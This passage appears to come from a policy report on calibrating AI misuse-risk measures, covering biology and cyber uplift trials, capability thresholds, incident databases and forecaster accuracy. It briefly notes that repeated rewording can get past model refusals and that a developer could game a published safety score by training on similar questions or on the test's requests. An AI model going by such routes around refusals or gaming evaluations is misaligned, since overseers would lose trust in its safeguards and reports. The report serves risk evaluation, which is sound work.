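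A low success rate on single requests is also a poor guide to how often people who keep trying will succeed. If every rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 versions would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, but people do persist. In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

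Capability scores have a different weakness as thresholds. If a company had decided in early 2025 to class models as dangerous once they outperformed most expert virologists, o3 would have met that threshold. The laboratory trial then found that access to o3 and other models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the work. A threshold based on hands-on uplift might have put the same models in a lower tier. Nobody knows which threshold would have been better, since skilled people may have gained more than novices.

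A developer could also easily game a published score by training a model on similar questions, or training it to refuse the particular requests in the test, without changing much else. Once every new model passes the threshold, the score no longer separates them. A fixed score works better as a trigger for closer examination than as the final decision. OpenAI uses its indicative thresholds as such a trigger.

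### What would improve calibration

METR proposes regular uplift trials, perhaps twice a year at first, to check whether benchmarks still predict how much a model helps people. Between trials, developers would use the benchmarks to assess individual releases. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, about the same as building a leading biology benchmark, and considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

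To measure variation inside a tier, a trial would need to give different groups different models. Researchers could choose three models with low, medium and high benchmark scores and see whether uplift rises with the score. A trial that pools several models of one generation gives only one data point, so it can't show how much uplift changes with benchmark score. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once participants are in place, but comparing the models separately would still take hundreds more people.

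METR's schedule also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. It can do this for a model it hosts, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. Trials may underestimate risk, because participants may take months to learn how to use a model well, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful.

Incident data would help assess the steps toward harm that trials can't test. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that connects misuse of AI models with malicious cyber activity. Developers can see suspicious requests on their own services, while security companies see the attacks, so combining their records could show which requests led to harm and which models attackers preferred. Common crimes such as fraud and ransomware would provide enough cases to check a risk estimate fairly quickly. Those cases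 would be much less useful for estimating the risk of mass-casualty attacks, which are rare and involve different people.

Researchers can also score forecasts after the results arrive. Before the laboratory trial ended, the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without AI and 5.2% with it.

| Forecasters | Median prediction without AI | Median prediction with AI |
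|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help more than it did, and the virologists overestimated its effect the most. This is weak evidence that virologists are generally worse at such forecasts, because it comes from only 17 of them and one trial. With a longer record, a developer could give more weight to forecasters who had been accurate and correct for groups that tend to guess too high. Parry and colleagues have already collected predictions for repeat trials. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so a new trial would test their calibration again.

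These records will not be easy to combine unless researchers use some of the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues point out that existing studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what the control group can use and how they score a plan. They propose setting all of these in advance, along with the size of effect that counts as material. Aguirre and colleagues want standard benchmarks for uplift in cyber attacks, and Murray and colleagues want every benchmark task to have a measure of difficulty.

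A shared reference model would also help. If each new trial included a group using the same older model, researchers could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better model or from easier tasks or more able participants. If 10% of people succeeded with the older model in one trial and 20% in the next, the second trial was probably easier, and researchers could allow for that when comparing newer models across the two. Developers would have to keep the older model available and unchanged long after they stopped selling it.
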